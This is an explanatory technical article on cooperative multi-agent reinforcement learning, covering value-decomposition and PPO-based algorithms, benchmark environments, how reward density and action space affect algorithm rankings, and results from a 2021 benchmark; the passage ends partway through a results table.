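# Benchmark Environments for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: How Reward Density and Action Space Affect Algorithm Rankings

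## The algorithms and the test environments

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents in the same world. In cooperative MARL, all the agents share one reward, as a team of warehouse robots might for each delivery. Researchers have proposed dozens of algorithms for this setting, and they compare them by training each one on the same simulated problems and scoring the resulting behaviour. The algorithm that does best on one set of problems may do badly on another.

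Researchers use the following terms loosely, so their meanings here are as follows. A *task* is one fully specified problem, such as one StarCraft map. An *environment* is a simulator that supplies a family of related tasks, and a *suite* is the set of tasks in a comparison. An *episode* is one run of a task, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in that run. A reward is *dense* if it is nonzero at most steps and *sparse* if it is nonzero only after rare events. The *action space* is the set of actions available to an agent, which is either a finite list (discrete) or a range of real numbers (continuous).

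### A team with one reward and partial sight

The standard formal model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $I$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of states. At each step, every agent $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$ from its own action space $A_i$, and these choices form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ gives the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after joint action $\mathbf{a}$. All agents receive the same reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, which makes the task cooperative. Each agent then receives an observation $o_i$ from its set $O_i$, with probabilities given by the function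 $O$. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

No agent observes the state directly. A robot may see only the squares around it, so it usually helps to remember the history $h_i$ of its own actions and observations. A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and a solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the team's expected return.

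Partial observability makes this very hard. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, an agent can face seven different observation histories over three steps, which allows $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies per agent and 16,384 pairs of policies. A fourth step raises the number of pairs above one billion. Exhaustive search is infeasible for problems of interest, so the algorithms below all learn approximate solutions from sampled experience.

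### Independent learning and centralised training

The simplest approach is independent learning. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own history and the team reward, and treats its teammates as part of the surroundings. The difficulty is that the surroundings keep changing, because the teammates are learning too. (The literature calls this non-stationarity.)

Training in a simulator can soften the problem, because the learning algorithm can read every agent's observations and actions, and often the true state as well. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses this extra information only during training, so each trained agent acts on its own history alone. Amato notes that CTDE has no formal definition, and counts as CTDE any method whose training uses information that the agents lack at execution time. By that standard, the line between CTDE and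 independent learning is blurry, because most implementations of "independent" algorithms let all agents share one neural network, with an agent's index as an extra input, and a shared network is a centralised component.

### Learning values: IQL, VDN and QMIX

Three of the five main algorithms build on Q-learning. A Q-value $Q(h,a)$ estimates the return that follows from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting well from then on. Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives each agent its own Q-function and, after every step, applies the update

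$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{u} Q_i(h_i',u)$$

where $r$ is the team reward, $h_i'$ the history one step later, $u$ any action the agent could take next and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1. The target $y$ is a slightly better estimate than the old one, because it includes the reward just received, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. The gap between the two, $y - Q_i(h_i,a_i)$, is the temporal-difference error. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value, and now and then a random one in order to explore.

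A small game shows what goes wrong. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, include the "climbing game" among their tasks. Agent 1 chooses a row, agent 2 a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
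| **Row 3** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best cell is worth 11, but the agents can get stuck at 7. While both explore at random, agent 1 never observes agent 2's choice, so its Q-values settle near the row averages (about 3.7, −7.7 and −6.3) and it comes to prefer row 1. Agent 2 comes to prefer column 3 for the same reason, and they earn 5. As exploration fades, they can adjust to each other and move up to 6 and then 7, where neither gains by changing its action alone.

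In practice the Q-function is a neural network, usually a recurrent one that summarises the history. Training uses a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the algorithm samples batches, and a target network, an older copy of the weights that keeps the learning target from shifting at every update. The stored steps come from when the teammates behaved differently, which worsens the problem of changing surroundings. IQL has no convergence guarantee, but it does well often enough that *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) calls it a surprisingly strong benchmark.

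Value decomposition keeps one Q-function per agent but trains them jointly, as parts of a single team value. The first widely used method of this kind was VDN, which *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced. VDN takes the team value to be a plain sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

The algorithm computes the temporal-difference error on the sum of the agents' individual values $Q_i$ and backpropagates it through every agent's network. The agents receive no individual rewards, so training fits the $Q_i$ only through their sum. After training, each agent uses its own network to pick the action with the highest $Q_i$. These separate choices also maximise the total because it is a sum of the $Q_i$.

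Rashid and colleagues observed that a sum is more restrictive than it needs to be. The property worth keeping is that the best joint action for the team consists of each agent's individually best action. For that it is enough that the team value never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Their algorithm, QMIX, replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network. With $\mathbf{q}$ as the vector of the agents' chosen Q-values, and one hidden layer, it has the form

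$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_2(s)^{\top}\, \sigma\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s)\big) + b_2(s), \qquad W_1, \mathbf{w}_2 \geq 0$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing non-linear function. The weights and biases are themselves outputs of further networks, called hypernetworks, which take the true state $s$ as input. An absolute-value step keeps the weights non-negative, and that secures the condition above. The biases can take any sign, so the state can influence the team value in any direction while each agent's value can only push it upwards. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer journal version, adds that such a network can approximate any monotonic function arbitrarily closely, though only in the limit of infinite width.

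QMIX trains all of its networks together. It minimises the squared temporal-difference error over a batch of $b$ steps from the replay buffer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(y_k - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}_k,\mathbf{a}_k,s_k;\theta)\big)^2, \qquad y_k = r_k + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}_k',\mathbf{a}',s_k';\theta^-)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta^-$ for those of the target network. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the monotonicity condition lets the algorithm find the maximum by choosing each agent's best action separately, which takes 50 comparisons. Standard QMIX needs a finite list of actions to compare, so it works only with discrete action spaces.

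The condition also limits which team values a mixture can represent. In the climbing game, agent 1's best row is the third if agent 2 picks column 1, the second if it picks column 2, and the first if it picks column 3. No monotonic mixture can represent this, because it must rank agent 1's rows in the same order whatever agent 2 does. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot perfectly represent any task in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same step. QPLEX, a later value-decomposition method, loosens the restriction by constraining only the advantages (how much worse each action is than the best one), so in principle it can represent every team value whose best joint action matches the agents' individual best actions.

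### Learning policies: IPPO and MAPPO

The other two main algorithms learn a policy directly. Both extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method, and both train two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates a value $V$, the return to expect from the current situation, and serves only during training. After each step the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic predicted:

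$$A = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

This is the simplest estimate of the advantage $A$. If it is positive, the action turned out better than expected and the actor should choose it more often.

How much more often is the delicate part, since a large step based on a few noisy samples can wreck a good policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) limits the step by clipping. Let $\rho = \pi_{new}(a_i \mid h_i) / \pi_{old}(a_i \mid h_i)$, the ratio between the action's probability under the updated policy and under the policy that gathered the data. PPO maximises the average of

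$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function forces $\rho$ into the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 2. Raising the action's probability by half gives $\min(3, 2.4) = 2.4$, exactly what a rise of 20 per cent gives, so there is no incentive to go further. With an advantage of −2 the objective stops improving once the probability has dropped by 20 per cent. Should an update move the policy the wrong way, for instance by making a bad action likelier, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the full penalty applies.

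Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) use the same actor objective, and the actor works from local information in both, but they differ in the critic's input. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) put IPPO forward as a form of independent learning. IPPO's critic estimates $V(h_i)$ from an agent's local information. MAPPO's critic estimates $V(s)$ from the global state, which makes MAPPO a CTDE method.

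The contents of the global state vary by environment. The particle tasks described below don't supply a global state, so Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, built one by concatenating all the agents' observations. For the StarCraft maps, they combined the simulator's global information with features specific to each agent. In their football scenarios, every agent already observes everything, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm.

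A critic that takes only the state as input also has a theoretical flaw. Amato illustrates it with a classic problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agents may listen before they open one. Listening ten times should raise the expected value, since the agents now know more, but the critic's estimate stays the same because the state (tiger left or tiger right) has not changed. The critic therefore undervalues gathering information. Giving it both state and history removes the bias. The flaw does little harm in SMAC, where agents can observe most of what matters.

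PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from data gathered by the current policy. It uses each batch for a few updates, then discards it. IQL, VDN and QMIX are *off-policy*, and their replay buffers let them learn from the same step many times. Off-policy methods therefore tend to need fewer simulated steps, so researchers comparing the two types must decide how many steps to give each. Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many environment steps as off-policy ones, arguing that simulation takes little compute. Yu and colleagues gave both the same limit in their StarCraft comparison with QMIX. Both choices are reasonable, but an equal limit favours off-policy methods, while the larger allowance favours on-policy ones.

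Three more actor-critic algorithms recur in later results. MAA2C is a simpler on-policy relative of MAPPO, with a centralised critic but no clipping and only one update per batch. COMA, also on-policy, compares the value of each agent's action with the average value of the alternatives that agent could have taken while its teammates' actions stay fixed. MADDPG is off-policy and was designed for continuous actions. Each actor outputs a deterministic action, and a critic with access to all agents' observations and actions provides the direction in which to adjust it.

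### What the agents do in each environment

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has been the field's most popular benchmark. Each agent controls one unit in a StarCraft II battle against the game's built-in AI. An agent observes the units within a fixed radius, and at each step it can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack an enemy in range. Medical units heal teammates instead of attacking. The number of actions therefore grows with the size of the enemy army, and on the map 2c_vs_64zg each of the two agents has 64 possible targets. Maps are named after the armies, so 27m_vs_30m has 27 marines fighting 30. By default, the team earns reward for damaging enemy units, killing them and winning, so it receives reward throughout the battle. An optional setting instead gives a single reward at the end for a win or a loss. SMACv2 keeps the same kind of battle and discrete actions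 but randomizes starting positions and unit types.

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) is far simpler. Agents are discs on a plane with a few landmarks, and episodes last 25 steps in the version that Papoudakis and colleagues used. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. They observe relative positions and lose reward at every step in proportion to the distance between each landmark and its nearest agent. In Speaker-Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the goal but cannot move, so it must learn to signal the goal to another agent that can. Papoudakis and colleagues used five discrete movement actions, although the simulator also accepts continuous ones. They label MPE as a dense-reward environment, which fits the distance-based tasks but fits Predator-Prey less well, because its three predators earn reward only by touching a faster prey.

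Papoudakis and colleagues wrote and released the next two environments because they found few MARL tasks in which exploration was the main difficulty. In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), agents walk on a grid and collect food. Every agent and every item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's. An agent observes either the whole grid or a small window, and has six actions: stay, move in four directions, and pick up. When a group loads an item, agent $i$ receives

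$$r^i = \frac{\text{item level} \times \text{level of agent } i}{\text{sum of all item levels} \times \text{sum of the loading agents' levels}}$$

*The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to the group's software, explains that cooperative experiments usually add these individual rewards into one. The agents' levels then cancel out, so for each item collected, the team receives that item's level divided by the sum of all the food levels. These rewards add up to 1 over a fully solved episode. Steps without a pickup give no reward.

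The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) is harder. Robots must find a requested shelf, load it and carry it to a workstation, then put it in an empty spot before they can load another. They earn a reward of 1 for the delivery and nothing for the other steps. Each robot observes only the 3×3 block of squares around it, and episodes last 500 steps by default. The paper lists four actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, load or unload), but the code includes a fifth, doing nothing. The smallest map is 11 by 11 squares, and a chance delivery is even less likely on larger maps.

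Overcooked, based on the video game, places two cooks in a cramped grid kitchen. They must put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it to score 20 points per soup as a team. Both cooks observe the whole kitchen and choose among six actions (four moves, waiting and interacting). The raw reward is sparse, but researchers commonly add small bonuses during training for useful steps such as putting an onion in the pot, so whether Overcooked counts as a sparse-reward task depends on the training set-up.

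VMAS is a two-dimensional physics simulator that runs many copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023), a software library for comparing multi-agent algorithms, includes 27 VMAS tasks and lists both discrete and continuous actions for the simulator. In Navigation, robots drive to their own goals without hitting one another. In Balance, they push a bar up from below and try to raise the package on top of it to a target without dropping it. Both tasks give rewards at each step based on progress towards the goal.

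*FACMAC* (Peng et al., 2020) introduced Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which adapts a set of single-robot control tasks so that each agent controls part of one body. For example, two agents may each control three joints of a running "half-cheetah". Each agent's action is a vector with one number between −1 and 1 for each joint it controls. An agent observes its own joints and, depending on a setting, those within a certain distance along the body. In most tasks, the team reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large actions, so the agents receive a reward at every step.

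Sparse rewards and continuous actions rarely occur together in these environments. LBF, RWARE and Overcooked reward only completed work and give agents a short list of actions, while the environments with continuous actions mostly reward progress at every step. The clearest exception is Continuous Predator-Prey, which Peng and colleagues adapted from MPE. Its three predators move continuously and receive +10 when one of them touches the prey and nothing otherwise, though touching the prey takes a much shorter chain of events than a delivery in RWARE. A researcher who moves from RWARE to Multi-Agent MuJoCo therefore changes both reward density and action space. If the ranking of algorithms also changes, the researcher cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two was responsible.

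| Environment | What earns reward | Reward density | Action space |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | Damage, kills, victory | Dense (sparse as an option) | Discrete |
| SMACv2 | Damage, kills, victory | Dense (sparse as an option) | Discrete |
| MPE | Mostly closeness to landmarks | Dense in most tasks | Discrete or continuous |
| LBF | Picking up food | Sparse, though less so than RWARE | Discrete |
| RWARE | Delivering a requested shelf | Very sparse | Discrete |
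| Overcooked | Serving soup | Sparse, unless training adds bonuses | Discrete |
| VMAS | Mostly progress towards a goal | Dense in most tasks | Discrete or continuous |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Mostly forward speed | Dense | Continuous |
| Continuous Predator-Prey | Touching the prey | Sparse | Continuous |

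## What reward density is and why it affects algorithms differently

The labels "dense" and "sparse" are easy to apply at the extremes, but many tasks fall in between, so a number is more useful than a label. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define one. They draw a task as a graph in which each state is a point and each possible transition is an arrow that carries a reward. If $E$ is the set of all arrows and $E^+$ the set of arrows that pay more than a base reward, typically zero, then the reward density is

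$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{|E^+|}{|E|}$$

A task has sparse rewards when $\mathcal{D}$ is above zero but far below 1. The definition sets no cut-off, so researchers can rank tasks by density without classifying each one as sparse or dense.

Reward density depends on how well the agents play as well as on the task. In RWARE, the best-trained teams in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues made about 49 deliveries in a 500-step episode, so they received a reward roughly once every ten steps. An untrained team in the same warehouse may go many episodes without a reward, so sparsity hurts most at the beginning of training.

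A nonzero reward can also be uninformative. If a task of fixed length subtracts one point at every step, whatever the agents do, every reward is nonzero but none helps an agent choose between actions. For this reason, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures sparsity by how much information an agent can gain from its decisions, rather than by counting rewards.

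### Delay, exploration and coordination

Researchers often call a task "sparse" when it is hard for some other reason, most commonly because its rewards are delayed. How late a reward arrives is separate from how often actions earn one. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an experiment on a lightweight copy of SMAC in which the simulator adds up all the rewards for damage and kills and gives the total when the battle ends. The task counts as sparse because there is only one reward per episode, but even a weak team that lands a few shots receives something, and a better team receives more. In RWARE, the reward comes at the same step as the delivery, but a weak team never completes a delivery.

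Papers use the terms "sparse" and "delayed" reward differently. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses "delayed" for reward that comes only at the end of an episode and "sparse" for the cases between that and immediate reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) treats sparse reward as a problem of long delay.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate the two mathematically. Their agent chooses a series of velocities and ends up wherever these carry it. It earns a large reward only if it finishes close to a target, and it learns by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO refines. When the agent's average endpoint starts far from the target, the learning time grows roughly as

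$$t \propto \frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the starting distance measured in effective target widths (the target's own width, enlarged by the agent's exploration noise). Moving the start from four widths away to six makes learning take roughly 9,000 times as long. Increasing the number of time steps before the reward has no such effect. It only adds a later phase in which the agent, already able to reach the target, straightens its path.

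That result probably understates the harm from delay in practice. The model averages over very many episodes, which removes the noise that makes it hard to tell which of many actions led to a late reward. It also has no learned value function, so it provides little evidence about Q-learning. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested VDN in a grid world where agents must block lasers so that their teammates can pass. They added a bonus for the first time each agent crosses each laser and delayed it by zero to four steps. The density was the same in every version, but the agents learned better policies the sooner the bonus came.

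Density is also a poor guide to how hard a reward is to find. In another experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small task with 101 transitions, three of which reach the goal and give a reward. They then disabled one to four of the unrewarded transitions. This raised the density slightly, from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but random play reached the goal less often, presumably because the disabled transitions had been useful.

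The need for several agents to act together is a further difficulty, and it can arise when rewards are plentiful. The penalty game in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues has this payoff table, with $k$ zero or negative:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |

With $k=0$, only three of the nine cells give a nonzero reward, and all nine algorithms in the study found a cell with reward 10. With $k=-25$, five cells give a nonzero reward, so the game is denser by that count, but all nine algorithms ended up at the cell with reward 2. As in the climbing game, the safe choice looks best while the teammate plays at random, because row 2 averages about 0.7 and rows 1 and 3 average −5.

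In other tasks, the reward is rare because agents must coordinate to earn it. Some LBF tasks require two agents to pick up an item at the same step, as the overview *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* explains. If both stand beside the item and choose at random from six actions, they succeed on average once in 36 tries. If the item required three agents, they would succeed once in 216.

### Borderline cases

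Papoudakis and colleagues rank rewards in LBF as sparser than in MPE and SMAC but less sparse than in RWARE. Density also varies between settings of the same environment. RWARE normally requests as many shelves as there are robots, but its hard setting requests half as many. According to *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, a guide by the simulator's developers, fewer requests make a chance delivery less likely, especially on a larger grid.

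In SMAC, the researcher chooses the reward density. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) recommends the default dense reward for fair comparisons. The sparse option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so an untrained team that loses every battle always receives −1, which gives it nothing to learn from. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls learning from wins and losses alone prohibitively hard in most SMAC tasks.

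The "sparse" version of SMAC in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is an intermediate setting that drops the reward for damage but keeps 10 points for each kill. How sparse it is depends on the map. On 27m_vs_30m, the team can earn up to 30 such rewards, but 2s_vs_1sc has only one enemy, so the only kill also wins the battle. Two studies that report results on "sparse SMAC" may therefore have trained agents on very different problems.

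The same goes for Overcooked and its optional training bonuses. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) trained without them in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of studies that use the bonuses in the same kitchen.

Adding such bonuses is called reward shaping, and it carries a risk, because agents may learn to collect them and neglect the goal. One form avoids this. As Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, explain, it adds

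$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\phi$ is any function that scores states, such as closeness to the pot. An agent that approaches the pot gains a little, and one that wanders off again gives the gain back. Circling therefore earns nothing overall, and the best policies stay the same. A flat bonus for each onion has no such guarantee.

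Pressure Plate appears to be mislabeled as a sparse-reward task. Agents walk through a row of locked rooms, and in each room one agent must stand on its own plate to hold the door open for the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the rewards as sparse, but they write in their appendix that each agent receives a reward at every step based on its distance from its plate. The *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* overview also calls the rewards dense. The scores are consistent with this. In the six-agent task, the worst average return was about −12,360, a loss of about 25 points per step for the team, or four per agent, over the default 500 steps. Rare events could hardly produce that total. Pressure Plate is a dense-reward task that demands a lot of coordination, so its results are not evidence about sparse rewards.

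### How long random play takes to find a reward

Before an algorithm can learn from a reward, its agents have to stumble on one. Suppose a reward requires ten correct choices in a row, and each choice is one of five actions. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{9{,}765{,}625}$$

or about once in 9.8 million attempts. In RWARE, Papoudakis and colleagues gave off-policy algorithms such as QMIX four million steps and on-policy algorithms such as MAPPO 40 million. If each attempt takes ten steps, four million steps allow 400,000 attempts, and the chance of even one success is about 4 per cent. With 40 million steps, it is about 34 per cent.

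Small changes in the task affect the number of successes more than the budget does. If the reward required eight correct choices, the smaller budget would yield about one success on average and the larger one about 13. If two agents both had to choose correctly at each of the ten steps, the odds would fall to one in 95 trillion, and a success would be very unlikely with either budget.

Real tasks are more forgiving than this combination lock. A robot in RWARE can reach a shelf by many routes, a wrong turn usually wastes a few steps rather than ending the attempt, and four robots have four chances. But a delivery usually takes more than ten steps. The calculation still matters when comparing algorithms, because an algorithm with ten times the budget has ten times as many chances to find the first reward, whether or not it learns better from it.

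### What the algorithms compute before the first reward

While every reward is zero, the Q-learning target is

$$y = 0 + \gamma \max_u Q(h',u)$$

which contains nothing but the network's own estimate for the next step. A new network produces small random numbers. If its best estimate for the next step is 0.05 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then the target is 0.0495, and training slowly shrinks all the values towards zero. Until then, the agent prefers whichever action the random starting weights happened to favour. VDN and QMIX are in the same position, since they compute the error on a team value whose target has the same form. There is no reward to divide among the agents.

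PPO does no better. Its critic also learns to predict zero, so the advantage becomes zero for every action. The clipped objective is then zero whatever the new policy does, and the actor has no reason to change. (Many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If all that remains is the critic's error, this amplifies noise and the policy drifts at random.)

The two kinds of learner do differ in how they keep exploring. PPO implementations usually add a small bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the policy. When all the advantages are zero, only this bonus remains, and it pushes the policy towards choosing every action equally often. Q-learners usually reduce their random exploration on a schedule. In *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the standard QMIX takes a random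 action with probability $\varepsilon$, which falls steadily during training (epsilon-greedy exploration). Once $\varepsilon$ reaches, say, 0.05, each of the four non-preferred actions has a 1 per cent chance. In the ten-step example, the agent's arbitrary preferences would typically be right at about two steps, and it would then succeed about once in $10^{16}$ attempts. A team that hasn't found a reward before $\varepsilon$ falls will therefore probably never find one.

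### What separates them once rewards arrive

When the team finally succeeds, PPO and Q-learning carry the reward's effect back to earlier actions at different speeds. Standard QMIX uses one-step targets, so a reward at step ten first changes only the Q-value at step ten. The Q-value at step nine can rise only after that, because its target depends on the estimate for step ten, and so on back to the start. The target network slows this further. If the algorithm updates that network by occasional copying, the effect moves back about one step per copy, apart from any generalisation between similar situations.

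PPO usually sums the errors over many later steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the estimate looks. With the common values $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward of 1 at step ten gives the first action an advantage of about 0.58 while the critic still predicts zero everywhere. An action 99 steps before the reward gets only about 0.002, so for long deliveries PPO also needs its critic to learn that intermediate states, such as carrying a requested shelf, are valuable. Q-learners can also use multi-step targets, but older data then cause more trouble because they reflect an outdated policy.

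The replay buffer creates a different problem. Suppose it holds 5,000 episodes, only one of them successful, and each update samples 32 episodes. The success then appears in about one update in 156. The updates in between train the network on failures, which can erode what it learned from the success because its weights are shared across situations. An on-policy learner sees the success in a small, fresh batch, where it makes up a larger share of the data, but uses that batch only a few times before discarding it. A Q-learner that makes one update per episode samples the success about 32 times before the buffer overwrites it. Which effect is larger depends on the settings. One possible remedy is prioritised replay, which samples surprising steps more often.

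Old data also don't reflect how teammates behave now. Papoudakis and colleagues argue that this makes it very hard for IQL to learn close coordination, while IPPO and other on-policy independent learners avoid the problem. The argument applies less to VDN and QMIX, which train on the joint action.

The way each algorithm picks actions also affects what it does after a success. A PPO update that raises the probability of each correct action by 20 per cent, from 0.20 to 0.24, makes the whole ten-step sequence about six times as likely. The team still succeeds only once in 1.6 million attempts, so one success is rarely enough for PPO to learn the sequence. Several successes close together can be enough, because the improvements multiply. After five such increases, each correct action has a probability of about one half, and the team succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

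A Q-learner's behaviour changes more abruptly. Once the correct action has a slightly higher value than the others, the agent takes it 96 per cent of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. When the correct action ranks highest at all ten steps, the agent completes the sequence about two times in three. Before that point, two agents that must both choose the correct action over their preferred one at the same step do so with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 tries. PPO agents can each give a promising action a moderate probability such as 0.3, in which case both take it at the same step 9 per cent of the time.

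### Does value decomposition need dense rewards?

Papoudakis and colleagues found that VDN and QMIX learned nothing in RWARE, and proposed that value decomposition works only when rewards are dense enough. A plausible explanation is that VDN trains only on the team's reward. After a single delivery by one of four robots, it could fit its training target by giving each robot a value of 0.25. Learning which robot deserved the credit takes many deliveries in which the other robots were doing different things, so with only a handful of rewards, the split remains mostly guesswork.

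There are good reasons to doubt this hypothesis. IQL, which doesn't decompose anything, also failed in RWARE, as did COMA and MADDPG. Like VDN and QMIX, these algorithms learn the values of actions, while the successful ones learn only the values of situations. All of the failing algorithms except COMA also had a tenth of the on-policy training budget. Insufficient exploration could also explain the failures. When Zhao and colleagues kept QMIX's network and added a bonus for rarely tried combinations of state and actions, average returns rose on all six of their sparse tasks, which would be surprising if decomposition itself were the main obstacle. Papadopoulos and colleagues reject the hypothesis outright, citing tasks where QMIX or QPLEX learned effective policies. Their LBF and RWARE examples count as evidence against it, but Pressure Plate doesn't because its rewards are dense.

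The most informative comparison would be IQL against VDN and QMIX, with equal budgets, on tasks sparse enough to be difficult but not so sparse that every score is zero. If decomposition is the problem, IQL should overtake the other two as rewards become sparser. All three should decline together if the problem is exploration, replay or one-step targets.

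## Experimental results under sparse rewards

Much of what researchers believe about sparse rewards in cooperative MARL comes from one experiment. In the 2021 version of their benchmark, Papoudakis and colleagues trained nine algorithms on 25 tasks, and only four learned to deliver shelves in RWARE with any regularity. Later studies used different training budgets, settings and tasks, and their rankings look different.

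### The 2021 benchmark

The 25 tasks were six matrix games (the climbing game and five versions of the penalty game), four MPE tasks, five SMAC maps, seven LBF tasks and three RWARE tasks. The nine algorithms were IQL, VDN, QMIX, IPPO, MAPPO, MAA2C, COMA, MADDPG and IA2C, which is MAA2C with an independent critic for each agent.

Papoudakis and colleagues chose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) separately for each algorithm in each environment. They picked one task per environment, tried a grid of settings with three training runs each, using different random seeds, and kept the settings that reached the highest return. In RWARE, the tuning task was Tiny 4p, the smallest warehouse with four robots. They then trained every algorithm on every task with five seeds, tested it 41 times during training over 100 episodes each time, and reported the best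 of the 41 test results, averaged over the seeds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

Grid search helps only if at least one setting in the grid earns reward. When an algorithm scores close to zero with every setting, the choice among them is largely chance, so the QMIX configuration used for the RWARE results may be far from the best one.

On-policy algorithms were trained for ten times as many environment steps as off-policy ones, with 20 million against 2 million in MPE and LBF, and 40 million against 4 million in SMAC and RWARE. Timings that Papadopoulos and colleagues later published allow a rough check of whether that was fair. They ran every algorithm for 40 million steps in RWARE, which took MAPPO 12 hours on average and QMIX 46. If time grows in proportion to steps, QMIX would need under five hours for 4 million steps, so the 2021 rule gave MAPPO about 2.6 times as much computing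 time as QMIX, whereas equal step counts give QMIX almost four times as much as MAPPO.

The RWARE scores below are roughly deliveries per 500-step episode. In LBF, a score of 1 means that the team collected all the food.

| Algorithm | Values it learns | RWARE steps (millions) | RWARE Tiny 2p | RWARE Tiny 4p | RWARE Small 4p | LBF 15x15-4p-3f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Situations | 40 | 21.16 | 49.42 | 27.00 | 0.96 |
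| IPPO | Situations | 40 | 20.22 | 31.82 | 19.78 | 0.98 |
| MAA2C | Situations | 40 | 8.38 | 32.50 | 10.30 | 1.00 |
| IA2C | Situations | 40 | 8.18 | 26.34 | 6.54 | 0.99 |
| COMA | Actions | 40 | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| VDN | Actions | 4 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| IQL | Actions | 4 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| MADDPG | Actions | 4 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
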